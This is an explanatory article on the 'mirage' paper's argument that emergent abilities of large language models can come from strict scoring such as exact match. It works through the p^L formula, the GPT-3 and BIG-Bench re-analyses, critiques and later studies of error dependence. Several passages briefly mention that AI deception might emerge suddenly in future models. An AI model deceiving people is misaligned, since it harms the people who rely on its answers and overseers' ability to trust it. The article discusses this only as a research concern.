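# The "mirage" paper's model of exact-match accuracy as per-token accuracy raised to answer length

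## What did the "mirage" paper claim, and how was it reported?

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University posted the "mirage" paper, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, online in April 2023 and presented it that December at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Researchers had reported that on some tests, large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, score close to zero up to a certain size, above which scores rise sharply. Many took this as a sign that new abilities appear suddenly as models grow. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the jump often comes from how researchers score the answers, and that the same answers, scored differently, show steady improvement.

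### Marking a four-digit sum

The correct answer to 4127 + 3586 is 7713. Language models read and write text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words or a few digits, and different models split numbers differently. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, "347" is a single token (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025, *Modular Arithmetic*), while Google's Gemma 2 9B handles numbers one digit at a time. The answer 7713 is therefore four tokens long for Gemma.

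Suppose the model writes 7703, which has three of the four digits right. Exact match gives an output 1 if it equals the whole target and 0 otherwise, then averages these scores over all the questions. Under this measure, 7703 scores 0, and so does 2946, which has no digit right. Token edit distance is less strict. It is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or substitute to turn the output into the target, so 7703 is off by 1 and 2946 is off by 4.

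A finer measure looks behind the written answer. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct token, averaged over tokens. If the correct digit gets a probability of 50%, the loss on that digit is 0.69; at 90% it is 0.11. So loss can fall a good deal while the exact-match score hardly moves, because all four digits have to come out right together before the score registers anything. (The mirage paper's central formula makes this exact by raising the accuracy on one token to the power of the answer's length.)

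Loss matters here because it tends to fall smoothly as model scale grows. Model scale means the size of a model, usually its number of parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. The curve is often a power law, and researchers call it a scaling law. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) cites loss curves that span more than seven orders of magnitude, but it focuses on tasks where performance did not seem to improve smoothly with scale.

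### Abilities that small models lack

Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, a definition that later work adopted. They wrote that nobody could therefore have predicted such an ability by extending the trend of the smaller models. Plotted against scale, performance stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance, a pattern they compared to a phase transition in physics.

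Arithmetic was a leading example. In Wei and colleagues' list, three-digit addition and subtraction appear at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3, the OpenAI model family that *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced. Four- and five-digit problems appear only at 175 billion, the largest size. LaMDA, a Google family, needed 68 billion on a similar arithmetic test. Llama 3 8B, a later model with fewer parameters than the GPT-3 model that first managed three-digit sums, got 100% on three-digit additions in a test by Baeumel and colleagues, though they left out sums that required carrying. Wei and colleagues had warned that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better data or training can lower it.

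Schaeffer and colleagues drew two defining properties of emergent abilities from this literature. The first is sharpness, meaning that the ability seems to go from absent to present all at once. The second is unpredictability, meaning that nobody seems able to foresee the scale at which this happens. Wei's one-line definition does not strictly require sharpness, since an ability could be missing at one billion parameters, grow steadily, and be solid at a hundred billion.

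The word "emergence" also has a broader sense, which has caused some of the later confusion. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, points out that every ability of a neural network is emergent in this sense, because engineers design only the network's structure and training procedure. Schaeffer and colleagues stated that they meant sharp and unpredictable changes in outputs, on specific tasks, as scale grows, and they were not disputing the broader claim.

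Safety researchers cared because a dangerous skill might appear the same way, "without warning," as Schaeffer and colleagues put it. A developer could test one model, find nothing alarming, and then train a larger one that has the skill. Wei and colleagues listed inadvertent deception and the synthesis of harmful content among the risks that might emerge in future models.

### The suspicion was older than the paper

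Wei and colleagues had already suggested that the scoring method might explain the apparent jumps in ability. They wrote that exact match on long answers "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence", and they thought similar logic might apply to arithmetic and to multi-step reasoning problems where only the final answer counts. They also checked the loss on six tasks with reported jumps and found that it improved even among small models whose scores on the ordinary metrics were flat and close to chance.

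They called strict marking "at best an incomplete explanation", for two reasons. It could not explain why the quality of intermediate reasoning steps also rose suddenly above chance. Jumps also appeared on many classification tasks, where the model only picks an option and there is no long answer in which small errors could add up. They added that no one could predict from the smooth loss curves the scale at which the jump would come.

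The tasks came from BIG-Bench. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports that 450 researchers put together the benchmark's 204 tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues credit BIG-Bench's creators with observing that accuracy on a task can appear to change sharply while cross-entropy does not, and with discussing whether the metric might be part of the cause. The Stanford group added a mathematical model with testable predictions and drew a much stronger conclusion.

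The "mirage" paper also explains emergence on classification tasks, using a second metric, Multiple Choice Grade, which is 1 if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise. With two options, a model whose probability for the correct one rises gradually from 45% to 55% goes from 0 to 1 on that question. This explanation doesn't use the formula about answer length, because no long answer is involved. By the paper's count, exact match and Multiple Choice Grade together account for more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench.

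### What Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo claimed

Schaeffer and colleagues' claim is about fixed model outputs, a condition that summaries tend to drop. They claim that, given one task, one family of models and the answers those models have already produced, a researcher can make an emergent ability appear or vanish by changing only the metric used to score the answers. The metrics that produce jumps distort the error rate per token, either nonlinearly, as exact match does, or with a sudden step, as Multiple Choice Grade does. They name too few test questions as a secondary cause. If a small model gets one sum in a thousand right, it will usually score zero on a test of a hundred sums. Having too few large models on the chart can sharpen the apparent jump further.

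Holding the outputs fixed is a good control, because if two charts of the same answers have different shapes, the models cannot be the reason. The "mirage" paper tested the idea by re-scoring GPT-3's arithmetic answers, surveying the published BIG-Bench results, and producing artificial jumps in image-recognition networks, where, to the researchers' knowledge, no one had reported such jumps before.

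Miranda used a school example to argue for partial credit in AIhub's interview *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024). A pupil who forgets to carry a one still gets some marks, and no teacher concludes from a single slip that the pupil cannot do mathematics. Miranda advised researchers to know what their metric does and not to be surprised by sharp jumps if it gives credit only for the exact string.

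Schaeffer and colleagues made a much weaker claim in the conference version of their paper than in the May 2023 preprint. In the preprint, they wrote that metric choice is "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the conference version, they changed this to "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and allowed that some abilities might really appear abruptly. In both versions, they cautioned readers not to take the paper "as claiming that large language models cannot display emergent abilities". In the final version, they added that only "some" of the earlier claims appear to be mirages. They left the title and most of the abstract unchanged.

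The "mirage" paper won one of the two Outstanding Main Track Paper awards at NeurIPS 2023, which received 13,300 submissions, according to *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards* (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, 2023).

### What the headlines made of it

The first coverage followed the preprint within days, so it drew on the bolder wording. Vice ran the story as *Scary 'Emergent' AI Abilities Are Just a 'Mirage' Produced by Researchers, Stanford Study Says*. The word "just" is misleading, because whether an ability is frightening depends on what a model can do with it, even if the model acquired it gradually. But the authors had given Vice some encouragement. In a joint email, they linked the idea of sudden abilities to fears of losing control of AI, and wrote that they had found "no giant leap of capability". That is a fair account of their result for GPT-3's addition under a partial-credit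 metric, but as a statement about AI models in general it goes beyond anything they tested.

The same email gave a more careful example. If baseball players are scored by the average distance they hit the ball, their scores spread out smoothly, but if they are scored by whether that average exceeds 325 feet, most get 0 and a few get 1. The authors told Vice that both metrics are valid. If so, a jump under the stricter metric accurately reflects how many players exceed 325 feet, and "mirage" is a strong word for it.

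Stanford HAI, the AI institute at the authors' university, published *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) on May 8. The headline omits qualifiers such as "some" or "may". A later subheading reads "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable", a term that roughly means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The text under it says readers need not worry about stumbling onto such a system by accident, and quotes Schaeffer as saying, "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

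This claim went furthest beyond the paper. The experiments covered two kinds of arithmetic, one benchmark and some small vision networks. They show that someone who already has the results can find a metric on which progress looks smooth. Predicting a new ability would require choosing such a metric in advance and knowing what level on it corresponds to that ability. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* gave the example of perplexity, a measure computed from loss. The commenter could not say at what perplexity a model becomes able to do novel biology research, so a straight-line trend in perplexity was of little help.

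The Stanford HAI article correctly describes exact match as harsh, because it gives an answer one digit off no more credit than a wildly wrong one. The article is less accurate when it reports that 25 of 29 metrics showed "continuous, linear growth". The conference version of the paper counts 39 metrics and reports no emergent abilities for most of them, which is a weaker finding than scores rising in a straight line.

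Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and educator, took the argument further still in a 2024 newsletter letter, *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*. He explains the paper soundly, comparing exact match to a combination lock that opens only when every digit is right. He then predicts that AI's capacity for deception will also grow gradually, that people will have plenty of time to spot problems, and that fears of an AI doomsday "will remain science fiction". Schaeffer and colleagues did not study deception, and a chart of performance against model size cannot show how much time people would have, because that depends on how fast developers scale up.

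Some outlets kept the hedges. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported in *AI's most puzzling aspect has just been challenged* that emergent abilities "may be more of a metric-induced mirage than a real phenomenon". Quanta Magazine's February 2024 article had a question as its headline, and the line beneath it described abilities that develop gradually and predictably "depending on how you measure them", a condition that most other headlines left out. The article also quoted several scientists who doubted that the paper had ruled out emergence. Koyejo's own summary there was moderate, attributing strong claims of emergence as much to researchers' choice of measurement as to the models themselves. When Wired republished the article, its headline stated without qualification that emergent abilities "are a mirage".

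Specialists also criticized how the paper presented its findings. In the LessWrong thread, one commenter agreed that many claims of emergence were overrated but called the title and abstract "overclaiming clickbait". A more favorable commenter stressed that, despite its provocative title, the paper does not say there is nothing to worry about, and valued it for suggesting how to make dangerous abilities easier to predict. Three years later, the unqualified claim that emergent abilities are a mirage has become somewhat less common, at least in teaching material. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) introduces emergent abilities as ones that appear suddenly, reports that the suddenness "has been contested", and says the metric explanation "might be" true.

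## How does the formula turn smooth gains into a jump?

Schaeffer and colleagues get from a scaling law to an exact-match score in three steps. They first suppose that the loss per token falls as a power law in N, the number of parameters:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is negative, so a larger N means a lower loss. When N equals c, the loss is exactly 1. A more negative α makes the loss fall faster as N grows. The paper uses a power law for illustration and does not need the loss to follow this particular curve.

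The next step turns loss into a probability. Because the loss is a negative natural logarithm, undoing the logarithm gives per-token accuracy:

p = exp(−loss) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

(exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.) Exact match needs all L tokens of the answer to be right. If the tokens are right or wrong independently of each other, which the authors concede in a footnote is not true, the probabilities multiply:

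exact match ≈ p^L = exp(−L(N/c)^α)

Under token edit distance, mistakes add up instead. Each of the L tokens is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected number of wrong tokens is:

token edit distance ≈ L(1 − p)

The true distance is usually a bit larger, because an output that is too long or too short costs extra deletions or insertions. (The paper's appendix prints this result as L(1 − ε), where ε is the error rate per token. That is a slip for Lε, and the main text has it right.)

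### A worked example

This example uses c = 1 billion, α = −0.5 and an answer of five tokens. These constants make the arithmetic easy and don't come from a real model. With α = −0.5, a model 100 times larger has a tenth of the loss.

| Parameters | Loss per token | Per-token accuracy | Exact match | Token edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.007 | 3.2 |
| 10 billion | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 1.4 |
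| 100 billion | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.5 |

Between 1 and 10 billion parameters, per-token accuracy roughly doubles while exact match rises thirtyfold. Edit distance improves by 1.8 tokens over the first tenfold increase in size and by only 0.9 over the next, whereas exact match gains 20 percentage points and then 40. Someone who saw only the exact-match column might conclude that the smallest model cannot do the task at all, although it gets more than a third of the tokens right.

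### How a small score becomes zero

The smallest model's true exact-match rate is 0.67%. On a test of 100 questions, it would score zero about 51% of the time (0.9933 to the power of 100). On a test of 1,000 questions, it would get about seven right on average and score zero only about once in 860 tests.

Schaeffer and colleagues call this a problem of resolution, the smallest interval that an instrument can measure. For exact match, they set the resolution at one divided by the number of questions. Edit distance is affected much less, because 100 five-token answers contain 500 tokens and the rate being measured is 0.37 rather than 0.007.

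Larger tests help only up to a point. With the same constants, a model with 100 million parameters would get about one answer in 7 million right. Researchers can also sample many answers to each question, but a rate that low is still impractical to measure in most cases.

Gaps between the larger models on the chart also contribute to the apparent jump. GPT-3 came in sizes of 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, among others. In the worked example, those four sizes give exact-match scores of 0.02%, 1.2%, 14% and 69%. The last two sizes differ by a factor of 26, and the chart has no model between them, so a smooth curve looks like a jump.

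### Two meanings of "sharp"

Whether longer answers make the jump sharper depends on what is on the horizontal axis.

Exact-match accuracy rises more steeply for longer answers when plotted against per-token accuracy, p. For a one-token answer, exact-match accuracy equals p, so p must rise from 0.10 to 0.90 to lift it from 10% to 90%. For five tokens, the same rise happens between p = 0.63 and p = 0.98. For 20 tokens, it happens between 0.89 and 0.995, so a model can go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding with a modest gain in p.

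But charts of emergent abilities usually have model scale on the horizontal axis, and that axis is logarithmic, meaning that each equal step multiplies the size by the same factor. Here the power law leads to a less intuitive result. The formula for exact match can absorb L into the constant c:

exp(−L(N/c)^α) = exp(−(N/C)^α), where C = c × L^(1/|α|)

The curve for an answer of L tokens is therefore the curve for a single token with a larger constant. On a logarithmic axis, this shifts the curve to the right by a factor of L^(1/|α|) without changing its shape. In the worked example the factor is 5², or 25, so a model with 25 billion parameters gets five-token answers right 37% of the time, just as a model with 1 billion does for single tokens. Raising accuracy from 10% to 90% takes about a 480-fold increase in model size, whatever the length of the answer.

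Slides from Stanford's ReFORM Reading Group (2026) give the formula in a similar form, exp(−A·e^(−αx)), where x is the logarithm of N and α is now positive. Answer length affects only A, which sets the curve's position, while α alone sets its steepness. The slides use A = 10,000 and α = 10 to show how abrupt the curve can be. With that α, doubling a model's size would cut its loss about a thousandfold, which is an extraordinarily steep scaling law. The abruptness in this example comes from that assumed scaling law, not from multiplying probabilities over a long answer.

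Longer answers look much more emergent in the paper's charts because the curve shifts toward larger models while the range of models stays the same. For a single token, the 1-billion-parameter model already scores 37%, so the low, flat part of the curve lies off the left edge of the chart. For five tokens, the flat part is in view. For 20 tokens, the curve has shifted 400-fold, and the three models score practically zero, 0.2% and 14%. The rise looks sudden, although the curve is no steeper than before.

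In the AIhub interview, Miranda said that the model produces sharp jumps even for a single token, because of the exponential, and that for longer answers "it should be even worse". Under the pure power law, the single-token curve does have the same shape as the curves for longer answers, so "worse" is wrong if it refers to steepness against the logarithm of model size. It is right if it refers to per-token accuracy or to how low the small models score.

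Longer answers shift the curve without changing its shape only if there is no chance floor and no irreducible loss, meaning loss that remains however large the model gets. The worked example gives a per-token accuracy of 4% at 100 million parameters, but random guessing would get 10% of digits right. A floor like that changes the shape of the curve's lower end as L grows. If 0.05 of loss per token never went away, exact match could not exceed 78% on five-token answers or 37% on 20-token ones, so longer answers would squash the curve as well as shift it. Irreducible loss may matter little for sums, which have a single correct answer, but it could matter a lot for translation or free text.

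The formula therefore explains why small models seem to lack an ability more successfully than why larger ones acquire it over a narrow range of sizes. It predicts a narrow range only if loss falls steeply or the models tested are far apart in size.

### Re-scoring GPT-3's arithmetic

To test these ideas, Schaeffer and colleagues queried the four GPT-3 sizes available through OpenAI's API in March 2023. The family included InstructGPT, which was trained to follow instructions. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. The researchers ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always writes the most probable token, and at temperature 1, where it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. The derivation strictly applies only at temperature 1, because at temperature 0 a model will always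 write a correct token that has a probability of 60%.

Under exact match, both tasks showed the jump when the answer had four or five digits. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved steadily with model size instead. Edit distance grew roughly linearly with answer length, as L(1 − p) implies.

The "mirage" paper also kept exact match and generated more test questions. With the larger test, every model scored above chance, including those that had seemed unable to do the task. Exact match fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, with each extra digit multiplying the score by a similar factor. This is the closest the paper comes to testing p^L, but it makes the comparison by eye and concludes only that the results "qualitatively" match its mathematical model.

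Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models: A Survey*, criticize the "mirage" paper for offering no error bounds or statistical tests for the match. They also see irregularities in the edit-distance curves that the paper calls smooth. I don't expect either side to settle the matter by looking at curves from four models.

Their objection about the axes is stronger. The paper plots exact match on a linear vertical axis when it shows the jump, and on a logarithmic one when it reports that the jump has gone. On a logarithmic axis, a rise from 10% to nearly 100% takes up no more room than a rise from 1% to 10%. Berti and colleagues ask whether going from 10% to 100% is not a significant jump. It is, and the formula implies that it should remain. The extra questions show that small models have some ability, but they don't flatten the rise.

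Berti and colleagues also doubt that edit distance measures skill at arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that writes 2724 is one token off but wrong by 7,000. This objection matters when judging whether a model can add, but it matters less for the "mirage" paper's narrower claim about fixed outputs.

### Counting metrics on BIG-Bench

Other model families with reported jumps, such as Google's PaLM, were closed to outsiders, so the researchers used published BIG-Bench results. They reasoned that if an ability really appears suddenly, the jump should show up under every reasonable metric, but if the metric causes the jump, jumps should cluster under a few metrics.

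For one of their two counts, Schaeffer and colleagues used a list that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, which includes 67 BIG-Bench tasks. For 25 of these, the ability appeared only in the largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters. They found the listed abilities under just 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. Their figure of more than 92% for exact match and Multiple Choice Grade also comes from this list.

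That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. If most do, most emergent abilities would appear under them whatever the cause. The figure also combines two mechanisms, because Multiple Choice Grade depends on a threshold rather than on p^L. A threshold makes the score on each question change suddenly, but the average over many questions will jump only if many of them change at about the same model size.

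The other count relied on an emergence score, which BIG-Bench's creators had called "breakthroughness". It is the gap between a family's best and worst results, divided by a typical step between neighboring model sizes:

emergence score = ± (highest − lowest) / √(median of the squared steps)

The sign is negative if the worst result comes from a larger model than the best one. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares this score with BIG-Bench's "linearity" measure, which uses the mean of the squared steps instead of the median. A single large step raises the mean a lot but barely changes the median, so a curve with one jump gets a high emergence score. Using the emergence score, Schaeffer and colleagues found possible emergence under at most 5 of the 39 metrics.

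Berti and colleagues report that the cutoff for emergence is a score of 100, which they consider far too strict. Their example is four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, the typical step is 10, and the emergence score is 85/10, or 8.5. Most people would call that a jump. They suggest that scores between 20 and 100 might reasonably qualify too, but their own example falls below that range.

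The main text of the mirage paper does not state a cutoff. In his 2024 write-up of the paper for the Austin ML Journal Club, Brian King says the group could not work out how the authors went from a spread of scores to a verdict of "possible" emergence. The group was also puzzled that the BIG-Bench metric named "accuracy" showed no sign of emergence, since the paper had presented accuracy as prone to it.

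The worked example's four accuracies for GPT-3's sizes, from 0.02% to 69%, have an emergence score of about 5. If the cutoff was 100, the test would miss the kind of jump that the formula produces. The score also depends heavily on how many weak models are on the chart. Five models at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.4% and 90% would have a score of about 900. A strict cutoff makes emergence look confined to fewer metrics, which favors the paper's conclusion, but the 92% figure does not depend on the cutoff.

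Schaeffer and colleagues add that some jumps may be flukes because there are so many combinations of task, metric and model family. They estimate about a million combinations, but their own figures (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families) multiply to 88,000.

### LaMDA's multiple-choice answers

BIG-Bench published LaMDA's outputs, so the researchers could re-score them. For tasks on which LaMDA showed a jump under Multiple Choice Grade, they switched to the Brier score, which measures error in probabilities. For a question with two outcomes, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave to the correct outcome. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score.

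Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, argue that much of this smooth improvement was not improvement at the task. A model that puts 90% on the wrong one of two options has a Brier score of 0.81, while one that always puts 50% on each gets 0.25. The score can therefore improve steadily as a model goes from being confidently wrong to merely guessing. Du and colleagues calculated the score for random guessing on each of the four tasks shown, assuming that the mirage paper had divided by the number of options, and found that only the largest LaMDA model beat it. If that assumption is right, the smaller models were no better than guessing under either metric, so their smooth improvement is weak evidence for a mirage. Berti and colleagues add that one of the four tasks, on Swahili proverbs, showed no jump even under the original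 metric.

### Making jumps in image networks

In the last set of experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues took image networks that improve smoothly with size and tried to create jumps by changing the metric.

The researchers trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on CIFAR100, a standard set of photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then defined a metric that counts only the images whose error is below a fixed cutoff, and for some cutoffs the score jumped at a certain network size. The cutoff creates a threshold effect, as it does in Multiple Choice Grade.

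Two other experiments are closer to p^L. In one, transformers, the type of network behind language models, classified sequences of handwritten characters and got credit only if every character was right. In the other, LeNet, an early image-recognition network, got credit only if it classified every handwritten digit in a group correctly. Both experiments showed apparent jumps, and for LeNet the effect was stronger when the chart included only a few network sizes.

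In the LeNet case, the digits in a group are separate test images, so the formula's independence assumption holds by design, whereas it is doubtful for the tokens of a sentence. A network that improves from 80% to 95% on single digits goes from 11% to 60% on groups of ten, where every digit must be right. This proves that a metric can create a jump from smooth progress, but whether one did so in a given language model depends on how that model's errors are distributed within an answer.

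## Are token errors independent, and what changes if they are not?

Schaeffer and colleagues admit that their independence assumption is untrue, but defend it because the results still qualitatively match the reported jumps. In the appendix, they also assume that every token has the same probability of being wrong, which they call "empirically false", and they leave the way errors depend on each other outside their scope.

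The formula p^L requires two different assumptions, that token errors are independent and that the accuracy rate is constant. Independence means that knowing whether one token is correct doesn't change the probability that the others are. A constant rate means that every token is equally hard, regardless of its position or the question. For example, tosses of five coins with different biases are independent, but the coins don't share a single probability of heads.

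The appendix's derivation of p^L is mathematically invalid. The authors take the logarithm of the exact-match score, which turns a product over tokens into a sum, then average it and undo the logarithm. But a wrong answer scores 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. If the model has any chance of making an error, the average is also minus infinity, and undoing the logarithm gives an accuracy of exactly 0. The authors joke that this approximation "would make most mathematicians cry". They didn't need it, since p^L follows in one line if the tokens are independent and equally hard. The formula is therefore still correct under those assumptions, but the derivation doesn't show how far off it is when they fail.

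### What needs no assumption

A language model writes one token at a time, and each probability takes account of the tokens already written. If each digit is a token, the chance of sampling the answer 7713 is

P(7) × P(7 | 7) × P(1 | 77) × P(3 | 771)

where P(1 | 77) is the probability of writing 1 after 77. (Strictly, there is one more factor, for stopping at that point.) This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds however strongly the tokens depend on each other, because the dependence is already inside the conditional probabilities.

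Researchers normally compute cross-entropy loss from the probability the model gives each correct token when the correct earlier tokens are in place. So for a single question with an answer of length L, exp(−loss) raised to the power L is exactly the chance of sampling the right answer. The assumption enters when one average p replaces probabilities that differ between positions or between questions.

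### Same average, different scores

The table shows three ways five-token answers can violate the assumptions. Here p is the share of correct tokens in the model's own answers.

| How the errors fall | Average p | p^5 | True exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always together | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Half the questions have p = 0.99, half 0.50 | 0.745 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Three positions have p = 0.99, two have 0.50 | 0.794 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

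If errors always occur together, every answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong. Exact match then equals per-token accuracy, p, and answer length causes no distortion.

Suppose half the questions are easy, with 99% per-token accuracy, and half are hard, with 50%, and that token errors are independent within each question. On 5-token answers, the model gets 95% of the easy questions and 3% of the hard ones right, so its true score is 49%. The formula gives 23%, because it averages the two per-token accuracies before raising the result to the answer length. The gap widens with length, and for 20-token answers the true score is 41% while the formula gives 0.3%.

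When some positions are harder than others, raising the average per-token accuracy to the answer length overestimates exact match, even if errors are independent. For example, if two tokens are each correct half the time, exact match can't exceed 25%, however accurate the other tokens are. This probably happens to some extent in addition, because a digit that depends on a carry is harder to get right than one that doesn't.

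If per-token accuracy averages 0.80 over five-token answers, exact-match accuracy can be anywhere from 0% (if every wrong token falls in a different answer) to 80%.

Edit distance doesn't have this problem. Averages add up whether or not the errors are related, so the expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p) in every row of the table. It is about 1.0 both when errors always occur together and when two positions are hard, although exact match is 80% in the first case and 24% in the second. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar mismatch between the two measures in real models. On a BIG-Bench word-unscrambling task, edit distance correlated poorly with exact match, and for most of the models it was about the same for easy and hard questions. If p^L held with a single p and answers of similar length, the two measures should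 correlate closely. This is only indirect evidence against the formula, since edit distance also counts surplus and missing tokens.

The model's estimate also depends on how a researcher measures p. Suppose the errors in a five-token answer always occur together. Given the correct earlier tokens, the first token is right 80% of the time and the other four are always right. Average per-token accuracy is then 0.96 instead of 0.80, and 0.96^5 is 0.82, very close to the true exact-match accuracy of 0.80.

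The "mirage" paper derives p from the average loss. With p defined this way, only differences between questions make the formula wrong, and for sampled answers of equal length it can be too low but never too high. It gives the correct 0.24 when accuracy differs by position, but 0.17 instead of the true 0.49 for the mix of easy and hard questions. Much of the argument about independence therefore depends on how p is defined.

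### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) provides some of the most direct evidence that errors depend on each other. It studies long chains of simple steps, such as looking up numbers and keeping a running sum. Its central finding is that a model becomes more likely to make new errors when it can see its own past ones, an effect called self-conditioning. When the researchers limited Google's Gemma 3 12B to its most recent turns, so that it could see fewer old mistakes, its performance improved significantly. Telling models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem.

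According to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), self-conditioning appeared in Qwen3 models from 4 to 32 billion parameters regardless of size, and went away when the models reasoned before answering.

Self-conditioning, where a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, violates independence but has no direct effect on exact match, because later errors can't lower a score that is already 0. Suppose a model gets each of five tokens right 90% of the time until it makes a mistake, and 50% of the time after that. Exact match is 0.9^5, or 59%, regardless of the accuracy after the first mistake. But the average accuracy over all tokens falls to 0.83, and raising that to the fifth power gives only 39%. Self-conditioning therefore makes p^L, per-token accuracy raised to answer length, underestimate exact match when p is measured on the model's own outputs.

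### Accuracy on longer tasks

If p^L is right and p is constant, exact-match accuracy should fall exponentially with length. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet. Without calculators or code, the models replaced each letter in a string with the next one in a small alphabet, added long integers, or multiplied strings of Pauli operators (symbols from quantum mechanics with simple multiplication rules). The researchers usually posed 100 problems at each length and measured length in letters, digits or operators rather than tokens.

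Accuracy fell faster than exponentially on all 19 combinations of model and task. It stayed near 100% for short problems and then collapsed, at lengths that ranged from 7 to 344. The researchers compared fits with a standard criterion that penalizes extra constants, on which a gap of 10 usually counts as decisive. The exponential law lost by at least 35 every time. They propose instead

accuracy = exp(−β₀ N α^(N−1))

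where N is the length of the task (not model size, as elsewhere), β₀ is a basic error rate and α is the factor by which that rate grows with each extra position. If α is 1, this is the ordinary exponential law. With β₀ = 0.001 and α = 1.05, accuracy is 98% at length 10, 58% at 50 and 13% at 70. The exponential law with the same β₀ gives 93% at 70.

The evidence for Hou and colleagues' formula is weaker than the evidence against the exponential. They tried three other curves with a plateau and a drop, and all three fitted about as well. One of these, a stretched exponential, did best on 14 of the 19 combinations, while their own formula did best on 3.

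They conclude that errors at different steps are not independent, but these curves cannot show that. If errors were independent but each position were a little harder than the one before, accuracy would follow exp(−aN − bN²), which is one of the curves that fitted well. The results rule out errors that are both independent and constant in rate, but they don't show which of those two assumptions is wrong.

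They do narrow down the explanation, though. A mix of easy and hard questions would bend the curve the other way, because the easy questions would keep the score up at long lengths. Errors spreading through the written answer can't cause the collapse either, because a fully correct answer has no errors to spread. Something must make the steps harder in longer tasks even when the answer so far is right. Mistakes in the hidden reasoning that some of these models do before answering could contribute, and so could the length of the whole reply, since each prompt contained ten problems.

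Hou and colleagues also tried splitting the Pauli problems into parts and prompting the model separately for each. Under p^L this should not raise accuracy, because the chance of getting both halves right is p^(L/2) × p^(L/2) = p^L. But for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the length at which accuracy dropped to 50% rose from about 80 operators to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost many of its correct partial results when it combined them.

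All of this is consistent with the roughly geometric decline that the "mirage" paper reported for GPT-3, because those answers had at most five digits. The largest α that Hou and colleagues found, 1.10, raises the error rate by less than 50% between length 1 and length 5, so the departure from a geometric decline would be hard to see by eye.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also report that (1 − r)^L, the same formula with r as the error rate, fits their data poorly. They used about 200,000 prompts to test Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight tasks, including reversing lists, multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. In their account, small inaccuracies in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, build up over a long task. The model writes a wrong token once the accumulated error passes a threshold. Accuracy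 is then the probability that the largest error during the task stays below the threshold:

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here c is the task length, r is now a noise rate per token, and q is roughly the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. γ(x, y) is the incomplete gamma function, the integral of t^(x−1)e^(−t) from 0 to y, and Γ(x) is the same integral from 0 to infinity. For q = 2 the formula reduces to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)), so if r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200.

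The formula fitted most of the data well but failed completely on plain addition with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they made it follow a fixed digit-by-digit procedure, the formula fitted again. This is reasonable support for their explanation and suggests that even a single model may not have one error rate for addition.

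Their c² comes from assuming that the small inaccuracies are correlated. When they assumed no correlation, c² became c and the fits were about as good, but the values of q were harder to interpret. The good fits are therefore not strong evidence of correlation. The two replacement formulas also differ for very long tasks. In Raju and Netrapalli's formula, accuracy eventually falls more slowly than an exponential, while in Hou and colleagues' formula it falls ever faster.

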